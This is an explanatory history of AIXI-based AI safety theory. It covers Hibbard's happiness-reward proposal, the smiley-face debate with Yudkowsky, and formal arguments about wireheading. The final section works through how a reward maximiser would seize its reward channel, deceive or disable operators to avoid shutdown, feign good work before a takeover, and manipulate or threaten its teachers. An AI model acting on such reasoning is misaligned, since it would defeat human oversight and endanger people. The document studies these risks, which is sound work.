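# Universal AI theorists and the safety of artificial general intelligence, 2002–2014

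## AIXI and the people who asked what it would do

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 to describe what a machine would do if it could consider every possible explanation of what it sees and plan ahead with unlimited computing time. Nobody can build such a machine, because no computer can finish the calculation that defines it. Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of the goal of artificial intelligence research, and the theory that has grown around it is called Universal AI.

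Between 2002 and 2014, a few researchers brought a different question to this theory, asking how very capable machines would go wrong. They asked whether a machine that maximises reward would do the task the reward stands for or get the reward some other way, and whether it would keep the goals its makers gave it. They wanted to argue about this with equations, and AIXI was defined precisely enough to let them.

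They were a scattered group. Hutter wrote his main early papers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute near Lugano, where Mark Ring later worked too. Ring's co-author Laurent Orseau became an associate professor in 2007 at AgroParisTech, a Paris school of agronomy and life sciences. Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center and had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines well before he took up Hutter's mathematics. Daniel Dewey wrote *Learning What to Value* (2011) at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Hutter and Orseau both now work at Google DeepMind.

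### How the agent chooses

In Hutter's model an agent and an environment take turns. At step t the agent outputs an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The history h is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and |h| is its length in steps. The agent learns about the world only from h. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as idealised computers that write to each other on shared tapes but keep their working memory private, a separation that later became a problem itself.

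Three functions complete the description. The utility function u assigns each history a value between 0 and 1. The horizon function w gives the weight w(t, k) that an agent planning at step t puts on the utility of a future step k. The prior ρ assigns probabilities to environments, and through them to histories. Ring and Orseau used these letters in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Hutter and Dewey instead wrote y for an action and x for a perception.

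With ha standing for the history h followed by the action a, two lines define the value of a situation:

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

The first line gives the value of a history as its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The second gives the value of an action as the probability-weighted average over every observation that might follow. Each line uses the other, so the calculation expands into a tree of all possible sequences of actions and observations out to the horizon. The agent then takes the action with the highest vₜ(ha).

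Different choices of u and w give different agents. AIXI is a reinforcement learner, so each observation includes a number r, the reward signal, and u(h) is the latest reward. For the horizon, Ring and Orseau weighted the next m steps 1 and all later steps 0. Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He also explained that reward flows only from the environment to the agent because humans would eventually be the environment and would want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong", an assumption the safety arguments strongly challenged.

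### A prior over every computable world

The recursion requires a ρ, but an agent in an unknown world has no obvious way to choose one. Hutter took his from Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s.

AIXI models every possible environment as a computer program q that takes actions as input and prints observations. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in it, the program prints exactly the observations in it. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each program the weight 2^−|q|, where |q| is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a history is the sum of the weights of all programs consistent with it. The probability of observing o after history h and action a, written ρ(o | ha), is the share of the consistent programs' weight that belongs to those that print o next. Equivalently,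 a universal computer could run random coin flips as its program, and short programs would come up more often. Hutter formed the name AIXI by combining AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for this prior.

The formula combines two old ideas. One, which Hutter credited to Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. The other is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The combination works very well for pure prediction, where the forecaster watches and does not interfere. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process μ generates a string of bits, the expected squared errors of ξ's forecasts, summed over all time, are at most about 0.35 times K(μ), plus a constant. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Because the sum is finite, the errors must approach zero over time.

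A toy case shows how the prior and the recursion work together. An agent chooses between two levers and considers only two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12. In both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.25. The right lever never gives a reward in the 10-bit program and always gives a reward of 1 in the 12-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so the agent starts with probability 0.8 on the 10-bit program and 0.2 on the 12-bit one.

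Suppose first that the agent looks only one step ahead. Left is worth 0.25 and right is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it pulls left. It will keep pulling left forever, because pulling the left lever gives it no information about which program is true.

Now suppose the agent looks two steps ahead. Pulling left pays 0.25, gives no information, and leaves left as the best second move, for a total of 0.5. Pulling right shows which program is correct. With probability 0.2 it pays 1, which rules out the short program, and a second pull pays 1 again. With probability 0.8 it pays nothing, which rules out the long program, and the agent then pulls left for 0.25. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6, so the agent pulls right. If it observes a payment of 0, it assigns all the probability to the short program and pulls left from then on.

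This agent tried the unknown lever without being told to explore, because the recursion assigned a value to finding out what the lever did. With the shorter horizon, that value was too low for the agent to try it. The full AIXI runs the same calculation over infinitely many programs.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter called AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". This is true by definition if intelligence means expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, because Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that maximises that average. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter and Orseau, call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents can still earn more reward than AIXI in particular environments.

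No agent could do well in every possible world. Hutter illustrated this with two worlds in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and action 1 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in must still choose, and either choice is catastrophic in one of them. A combination lock poses a similar problem, because if only one of a huge number of actions earns a reward, the agent can only try them one by one. Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction has no equally general counterpart for action, because a forecaster can keep predicting after an error, while an agent may be unable to recover from one.

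Hutter looked for other guarantees and proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) plays down this result. It argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because an ordinary self-driving system starts out knowing about roads, while AIXI's advantage lies in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

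A year later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the guarantee was empty. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any behaviour, however foolish, some computable world rewards exactly that behaviour. The paper also examined a detail that Hutter had treated as minor in 2003. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine. For prediction, the choice of language makes only a constant difference, but Leike and Hutter found that an unlucky choice can ruin AIXI's behaviour. The heaven-and-hell worlds suggest how. If the shortest programs in the chosen language describe worlds where any departure from some fixed routine leads to hell, AIXI will stick to the routine and never collect the evidence that the threat was unreal.

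In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to learn, in the long run, to act as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start, at least in every case that mattered. But Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, achieves this in all computable environments, even approximately. As the two levers suggest, this is because an agent can rationally stop exploring too soon.

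AIXI remains optimal only relative to a prior, and the prior is a choice. The measure of intelligence that Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, derived from AIXI in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) also depends on that choice. It takes an agent's expected total reward in every computable environment, multiplies each by 2^−K, where K is the complexity of that environment, and adds up the results. AIXI gets the top score. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes explicit that this is circular, since an agent has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence exactly when it is optimal under the prior.

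Some critics object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts tying intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues reply, in effect, that the weighting follows from first principles. That is a fair defence of preferring simplicity in general, but it doesn't settle which language to measure simplicity in, and Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can matter a great deal.

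### Why no computer can run it

AIXI needs the total weight of all programs consistent with a history. Calculating this weight requires knowing which programs will eventually print the right observations and which will run for ever without doing so, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent built to this specification would therefore compute for ever and never act.

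Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program can compute AIXI, even one that keeps improving its guess and only has to get it right eventually. Hutter had described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", which suggests that such a program exists. Such a program does exist for an agent that comes within any chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward.

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t per step. It is computable, but its computing time grows as t · 2^l. For 100-byte programs, 2^l has 241 digits.

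### The appeal of an impossible machine

Hutter worked on AIXI, a theoretical machine, because he thought AI researchers had to define their problem before speed became the obstacle. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could search every line of play, but driving a car would still be hard, since nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. AIXI was a proposal for defining the problem of AI precisely. Legg shared this motive, and he and Veness argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that without a precise definition of intelligence, the field would have no reliable way to measure its progress.

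Safety gave an even better reason to study AIXI. When a weak system does the wrong thing, its designers can hope that a smarter version will do the right thing. There is much less reason to hope for this with an agent that already has unlimited computing power and a hypothesis for every computable world. If it goes wrong, the first thing to suspect is the goal it was given. Ring and Orseau similarly chose uncomputable agents because only these can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in reasoning about the limits of computable agents.

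Some of these researchers also wanted proofs. Steve Omohundro had argued in a 2008 paper that advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from interference. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) called that paper closely reasoned but non-mathematical, and valued Hutter's framework because it allows researchers to prove properties of agents. In a 2013 interview with MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*), Orseau said it was very hard to know whether a cognitive architecture, the kind of large hand-built design that some researchers favoured, would still work correctly after several decades. He said a simple, general design with a convergence proof could give confidence "for more than a few days ahead".

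The results often lacked full proofs. Ring and Orseau labelled theirs "statements", supported them with "arguments", and proved what they could. They also expected their learning agents to eventually behave like agents that know the true environment. That expectation fails in general, for the same reason that it fails for AIXI.

The problem with the universal prior did only limited damage to this work. Hibbard noticed that Ring and Orseau's argument about agents that deceive their own senses holds for any ρ. It assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility by the recursion above and has learned, by whatever means, what its actions can do. It would therefore hold even if AIXI could no longer be called the best of all agents.

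### Universal AI in 2026

The theory is still in use, and its founders now present AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, place machine intelligence on a continuous scale inspired by the Legg–Hutter measure. Human-level AI matches a median person. Superintelligence starts roughly where a system outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. AIXI is at the top of the scale, and computable systems can approach it but never reach it.

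They concede that modern AI has arguably not been driven mainly by Universal AI theory, and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a blueprint for a combustion engine. They list AIXI's incomputability as a shortcoming and question whether an average over all computable worlds is the right measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. AIXI also falls outside the class of environments it can consider, so it cannot model itself as part of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have tried to solve this problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The report understates the importance of the choice of universal machine, saying only that it may matter in practice, although Leike and Hutter had proved that it can be ruinous.

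AIXI and the other established universal agents model the environment and plan inside the model, whereas much practical reinforcement learning skips the model and learns directly which actions lead to reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present the first model-free universal agent with a proof that it is near-optimal in the long run. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own future reward for each available action and takes the action with the best forecast, except that at a small fixed rate it acts at random. This exploration lets it reach a standard that Lattimore and Hutter had ruled out for AIXI. The proof assumes that the correct forecast is among the hypotheses AIQI starts with, which is a demanding condition because the correct forecast depends on AIQI's own behaviour.

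In the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast range of sources is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Recent work indicates that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and combining it with planning begins to resemble Hutter's recipe. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could go a long way towards superintelligence, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

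## Hibbard's proposal that machines should value human happiness

Hibbard's first proposal for safe machines contained no mathematics. He published it in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics* that summarised a book he had drafted online. The book was published in 2002 under the same title. Hibbard expected machines to become more intelligent than people within about a hundred years, and he thought their power would come from knowing people. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine running on the internet's servers might know billions and could manipulate society in ways that no human would understand.

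### Values instead of laws

The best-known plan for controlling such machines came from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, who gave robots three laws: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. Hibbard thought no such list could work, because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. Letting the machines judge their own laws would provide no safeguard, and human judges would be overwhelmed by the complexity of the cases, as he argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002). He saw the same weakness in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, because the world is too complicated for any fixed list. He also worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

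Hibbard wanted to control the motives a machine would learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and does more of whatever brings reward. Hibbard believed that brains work this way, with emotions supplying the reward, so whoever chooses a machine's emotions also chooses what it will learn to do. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into a much more capable machine as the source of its rewards and punishments (the reward signal r in Hutter's terms). The capable machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat those predictions as rewards, and Hibbard called the resulting motive love.

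Hibbard saw some of the dangers in his proposal. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he proposed a mother's love as the model, since a mother values each child and puts her energy where a child needs it. He thought the machine should have no values in its own interest. Even a desire for human company was risky, so he suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with it, which would lead it to try to be attractive and not force itself on anyone. In an email about his book, Hibbard (2003) said the machine's teachers should be well-adjusted people who had passed the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons.

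The image of the mother is appealing, but a reinforcement learner needs a number to maximise, and Hibbard didn't explain in the column how to derive one from that image. By 2008, in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, he was writing openly about combining the happiness of many minds into a single reinforcement value, but he left the details to be worked out.

### The case for regulation

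Hibbard regarded the column as mainly political. He thought the organisations that paid for the most powerful machines would choose those machines' values, so corporations would build machines to pursue profit and governments would build machines to pursue political and military power, even if researchers had good intentions. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he wrote that the dangerous machines would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations rather than the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks.

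There he was criticizing the Singularity Institute and its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected any rules Congress adopted to be unworkable. The institute relied more on the hope that the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to make AI safe. Hibbard wanted a public movement like those that had won safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He rejected the complete ban that the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000, because he thought voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. But the movement could not wait for a disaster, as earlier safety campaigns had, because superintelligent machines might come to dominate the debate about their own regulation.

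Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation in enough detail to enforce. On 29 May 2003, Hibbard proposed that any device that learns and can perform at least N operations per second, where N might be about 10^15, must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the happiness recogniser. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, while a looser version would license private projects and put inspectors inside their design teams. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and an international body like the nuclear inspectorate would oversee treaties. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of law enforcement and listed ways the plan could fail, including that somebody might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second,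 far below the threshold.

The case for public control does not depend on any particular theory of what machines should value, but the draft rule did, because it would have written Hibbard's technical proposal into law. If rewarding a machine for recognised happiness is dangerous, the rule would have required a dangerous design.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the same day that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows", and he also attacked the rule itself. In a passage that Hibbard quoted the next morning, Yudkowsky argued that a bliss drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the required value, and that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins.

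In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk that replaced the mannequins with pictures. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recogniser would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He explained his argument most fully in an email of 12 June 2006 and the post *Magical Categories* (2008), and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The machine's reward comes from whatever function the training produced, which may differ from what the trainers had in mind.
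2. Many different functions fit the same training examples and disagree about cases outside them.
3. The training examples will leave out things that only a superintelligence could make, such as molecular smiley faces.
4. A machine that maximises the function's output will look for the cheapest things that score highly, and some of these may not be happy people.
5. By the time the machine can make such things, it will be too powerful for anyone to correct.

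Many functions can fit the same examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. A concept of "smile" classifies each image as a smile or a non-smile, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a trainer would have to label every possible image to single out one concept from examples alone. Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some concepts before they see any data, much as the universal prior favours short programs. However, they may not favour the concept their trainers wanted.

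Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he had never traced and that may not be true. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network correctly sorts another 100 photographs that they had held back. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same examples.

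The arithmetic shows that a bad concept can fit the data, but not that a learner is likely to choose one, let alone one that picks out smiley faces. The argument depends mostly on the maximising. Rare errors in an ordinary classifier usually do little harm, because the cases that trigger them seldom come up. A machine that searches everything it could build for the highest score is looking for exactly those cases, and it needs to find only one.

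### Hibbard's replies

In his first email about the draft, on 5 June 2006, Hibbard insisted that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition better than a human's. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky answered that the ability to tell two things apart was irrelevant. Any computer can detect that a picture of a smiley face and a photograph of a person are different strings of bits, but the recogniser can still put both in the "happy" class. More intelligence would not help, because the machine would have no reason to correct a classification that its designers regret. "The AI *is* the code", as Yudkowsky had put it a week earlier, whereas people tend to imagine a machine that reads its own code, sees what the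 programmers meant and makes allowances. There is therefore no contradiction in a machine that knows a smiley face is not a person and still makes billions of them.

Hibbard gave a stronger reply on 15 June. He accepted that "classify" was a better word than "recognise", but pointed out that people largely agree about what counts as human. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. This answers the question of where the missing information would come from, but it is no longer the 2001 design, as Hibbard himself acknowledged. In an email of 7 June he had repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the version in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) instead. In that version, one set of learning processes keeps relearning what humans and their happiness look like, and is rewarded by human agreement.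 Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded by happiness as the first set currently recognises it.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He argued that the machine could now make tiny speakers that chirped their approval, and count that as agreement. The worry is fair, because the 2004 design requires agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans", so the recogniser determines whose agreement counts. Relearning is an improvement on a fixed recogniser as long as people can still correct the machine. But if the machine ever mistakes a speaker for a person, the speaker's approval helps to confirm the mistake.

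Hibbard also believed that intelligence would enrich simple values. In 2003 he compared the machine to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later, as it understands the world better, for much more. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him too, but that he had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. Both of these examples are human, and Yudkowsky (2002) had already objected that human altruism came from very specific evolutionary pressures, which a machine would not share, and that reinforcement alone would not reproduce it.

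Hibbard proposed that the machine keep counting the dead at the lowest happiness value, to stop it from killing unhappy people. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10, nine people are at 8 and one is at 2. The average is 7.4. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8, so the machine gains from the death. If the dead person is counted as 0, the average falls to 7.2.

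The repair works for averages but fits badly with another of his ideas. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he drew on the philosopher John Rawls to propose that machines should maximise the happiness of the least happy. He noticed that people whom nothing could console might then take up all of a machine's attention. The dead make this problem worse, because once one person has died, the lowest score is 0 whatever the machine does, and the principle, taken literally, gives it no reason to help anybody.

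### Recognition and the right target

Much of the dispute repeated the same points without progress because it mixed the question of whether a machine can recognise happiness as people do with the question of whether a powerful machine should maximise recognised happiness at all. The smiley-face objection and nearly everything Hibbard wrote in reply concern the first question.

Yudkowsky had questioned the choice of target at the start, in December 2002, when he asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what Hibbard really wanted, and how the design would recover from a philosophical mistake by its programmers. In *Magical Categories* he supposed that Hibbard had succeeded completely, and that the machine's concept of a smile covered exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.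 But Yudkowsky also added to the confusion in 2006, when Hibbard asked whether he was alleging a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. He answered friendliness, but spent most of his email on classification.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, put the point about the target more clearly. Powell said that a machine built to Hibbard's improved design, with accurate recognition and the dead included, would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June 2006 that the machine should value long-term life satisfaction, which most people see in those who have love, meaningful work and good conversation, but not in someone whose brain is permanently stimulated. This is a serious answer to the drugged-population scenario. He then asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them they plainly wouldn't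 want. Powell replied that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy.

Powell was right, because knowing that people object gives the machine a reason to stop only if their objections lower its score. Hibbard's last answer was that they would, because people express their emotions partly through what they say. That protects people as long as they go on objecting, but not from a machine that first changes them into people who don't object.

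The two questions overlap, because recognising a happy human can require moral judgement. Yudkowsky's example was a patient on life support whose brain has been largely destroyed. Examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off the support is murder, because the ancient Greeks never faced the question. New technology keeps producing cases that people settle by arguing about what matters, and a superintelligence would produce many more. Human-level recognition was therefore a much larger demand than Hibbard made it sound, and his appeal to consensus works less well for new cases on which people have not yet agreed.

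### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, about a column he had written for a magazine's VisFiles section. The error was that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He said the 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions of his proposal all had this error. He called it a specific case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had described in a 2005 book and Dewey in *Learning What to Value*. It is closely related to wireheading. He said that his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, part of his later mathematical work, had superseded the proposal.

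This concedes that the target itself is a problem. The machine in the note modifies people so that they are easy to satisfy. It recognises satisfaction correctly, and the people may really be satisfied. Continual relearning would not help, because a machine that can change people can also change the consensus it is supposed to learn from. Hibbard credited Hutter and Dewey with this point, though Powell had come very close to it six years earlier.

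Hibbard did not concede the point about recognition. In the note, he still treats the smiley-face argument as wrong, refers readers to his 2006 reply, and adds that his own admission has made the argument "moot". Earlier that year, in the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he had said that Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author were too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He also did not withdraw his case for regulation. Calling the argument moot goes too far, because any design that depends on a learned concept of a person still has to get that concept right, however it uses it.

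### Loosemore's criticism

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, agreed with Hibbard that it was incoherent to suppose a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity while its motivation code treated smiley faces as human happiness. He also argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities unreliable and its reasoning sometimes wrong. If its programmers protested that it had reached an absurd conclusion, it ought to consider that they might be right. Loosemore argued that the disaster stories are plausible only if the machine ignores all this and treats its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

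He also proposed checking code, which would compare the machine's motivation with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had thought this an extremely good idea in 2011, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why a machine that must check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first.

Yudkowsky's example leaves a gap, because a rule that requires permission first is different from a goal of obtaining approval. But the rule must then cover every action that could influence the answer, and somebody has to write it or train it. The infallibility argument has a deeper problem. It applies to beliefs, and the machine that makes smiley faces need not hold any false beliefs. It can correctly believe that its programmers are horrified, that they meant something else and that its training went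 wrong. If its reward still comes from the recogniser, these beliefs don't change which action scores highest. Loosemore's argument would apply to a machine that treated its goal as an uncertain guess about what people wanted, but Hibbard's machine was not designed to do that.

Loosemore doubted that logic-based machines with explicit goals would ever reach general intelligence. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, and pointed out that about seven billion minds of that kind already existed. Human beings show that such minds are possible, but not that an engineered one would have decent motives. Loosemore's prediction that even a badly designed machine would redesign itself to be safe has very little support.

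### What a formal model would have settled

Hibbard defended reinforcement learning as a framework and said he had never committed himself to a particular algorithm. If a critic found a fault in one algorithm, Hibbard could answer that a superintelligence would use another. Yudkowsky complained that by that reasoning he himself could claim that friendly AI needed only a computer program, and treat the choice of program as an implementation issue. Yudkowsky's own example had a similar weakness, because he never specified the recogniser that would prefer smiley faces or the learning method that would produce it.

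The recursion that defines AIXI shows that Hibbard and Yudkowsky needed a definite recogniser and a definite set of possible actions to determine which of them was right. Suppose the utility of a history is the recogniser's score for the latest observation, and the machine has two plans. Helping people earns a score of 0.9 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 0.72. Making pictures always succeeds and earns a score of x. The machine will make pictures if x is greater than 0.72 and help people if x is less. Hibbard was in effect claiming that x would be close to zero, while Yudkowsky was claiming that something a superintelligence could make would score high enough.

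Yudkowsky knew that such a model existed. In his email of 6 June 2006, he described Hutter's as the only AI proposal rigorous enough that its author could not dodge criticism by appealing to a different algorithm. He told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as his example, but explaining it would have taken far too much space.

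## Why a reward maximiser would take over its own reward

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about what a happiness recogniser would count as happiness. A machine that can act on the world may get a high score more easily by interfering with the recogniser or with the number it sends. Researchers call this wireheading. The definition of AIXI let them work out when an agent would do it.

### What counts as wireheading

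The term "wireheading" comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. A rat could press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain, and it learned to keep pressing. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) points out that a reinforcement learner able to raise its own observed reward is in the same position as the rat. The analogy is looser for an agent without a reward signal, which has no equivalent of the wire. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a formal model of altered observations, is one way to extend it.

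Two other failures resemble wireheading. Suppose a chess program earns a reward for every piece it captures. If it delays checkmate to capture more pieces, the reward is badly specified, because the scoring works as intended but scores the wrong thing. If it sends a malformed move that crashes its opponent, and the tournament counts the crash as a loss for the opponent, it is exploiting a flawed test. If it overwrites the memory that holds its score, it is wireheading, and it can get reward without playing chess.

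*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes much the same distinction between existing agents that use glitches to win video games and agents that assign themselves reward "by fiat", for instance by tampering with the sensor that counts the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that many reward functions are trained on human feedback, so an agent can corrupt the feedback without changing the program that computes the reward.

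Designers can replace a flawed test or a badly chosen reward with a better one, but neither repair helps once the agent controls the reward signal.

### The argument, step by step

1. The agent chooses whatever actions lead to the most expected future reward.
2. It learns that its reward comes from a physical process, such as a person pressing a button or a sensor sending a signal down a cable.
3. Some of its actions can change that process.
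4. Changing the process pays more than doing the task.
5. People who might repair the process or switch the machine off put its future reward at risk, so it gains by deceiving or disabling them.

AIXI meets the first condition by definition. It can also meet the second and third, even though Hutter's strict separation of agent and environment prevents it from altering its own workings, because the button, the cable and the person are all part of the environment. AIXI predicts and acts on them as it would anything else. An unlucky prior could stop it from exploring, and so from learning how they work, but that would be a poor thing to rely on for safety.

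Whether a reward maximiser would seize the button that controls its reward depends on its chance of success and the rewards at stake. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead, and doing its assigned work yields 0.6 a step, or 600 in total. Seizing the button takes 30 steps without reward and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the agent collects 1 at each of the remaining 970 steps. If it fails, the operators switch the agent off and it gets no further reward. The expected reward from trying is 970p, which exceeds 600 if p is above about 0.62, so the agent will then make the attempt.

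A weak agent therefore works honestly, while a strong agent running the same code does not. Operators could not predict what happens at p = 0.9 from years of good behaviour at p = 0.3.

Suppose that the agent has seized the button, but at every step people still have a 0.1% chance of switching it off for good before the reward arrives. Its expected reward falls from 970 to about 620. Removing that chance is therefore worth about 350 to the agent, more than half of what it could have earned by working honestly the whole time. This is also why a successful wireheader would not simply sit and press its button, unless it could do nothing to make the button safer.

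The argument does not show that the agent would kill anybody. It might be easier for the agent to bribe its operators, or to put the button on a spaceship and leave. But the agent gives human survival no weight of its own when it compares plans, so the outcome depends on which plan is easiest and safest for it.

Whether an agent tries to take over its reward also depends on its time horizon. An agent that plans only 50 steps ahead can earn 30 by working and at most 20 by seizing the button, so it never tries. At the opposite extreme, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that compares its present reward with maximal reward at every step for ever. Such a system would need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and the paper argues that securing them could mean controlling much of the economy. Before the takeover, it might do its assigned work only to avoid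 suspicion. The paper calls this scenario speculative, but it follows fairly directly from the five premises and a very long horizon.

### Hutter's early remarks

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and his 2005 book, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He called this a "general sociological problem" that any successful AI would cause and that had nothing specifically to do with AIXI. The closing discussion of his first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), covers training, consciousness and non-computable physics but does not mention this problem.

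Hutter was less worried about direct tampering. He thought that AIXI, with no humans to manipulate, might hack its reward feedback, but would probably resist the temptation, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. In the example above, an agent that hacks its reward at once, neglects its upkeep and breaks down after 20 steps gets a total reward of only 20, so it does better to keep working. But Hutter's argument doesn't cover an agent that can secure its power supply first, because that agent can then hack its reward without breaking down.

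Hibbard explained that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he cares about his health and his wife, and he can foresee that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued them. A pure reward maximiser such as AIXI cares only about reward, so it has no such reason to abstain.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter still answered "likely no" to the question of whether AIXI would take drugs, but he pointed readers to Ring and Orseau's paper, where they argue the opposite. He also listed threatening the teacher for more reward as a form of manipulation. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he raised the same questions for a wider audience and left open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers". Oddly, he accepted the threats more readily than the reward hacking, even though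 an agent that quietly hacks its own reward can at least leave people alone.

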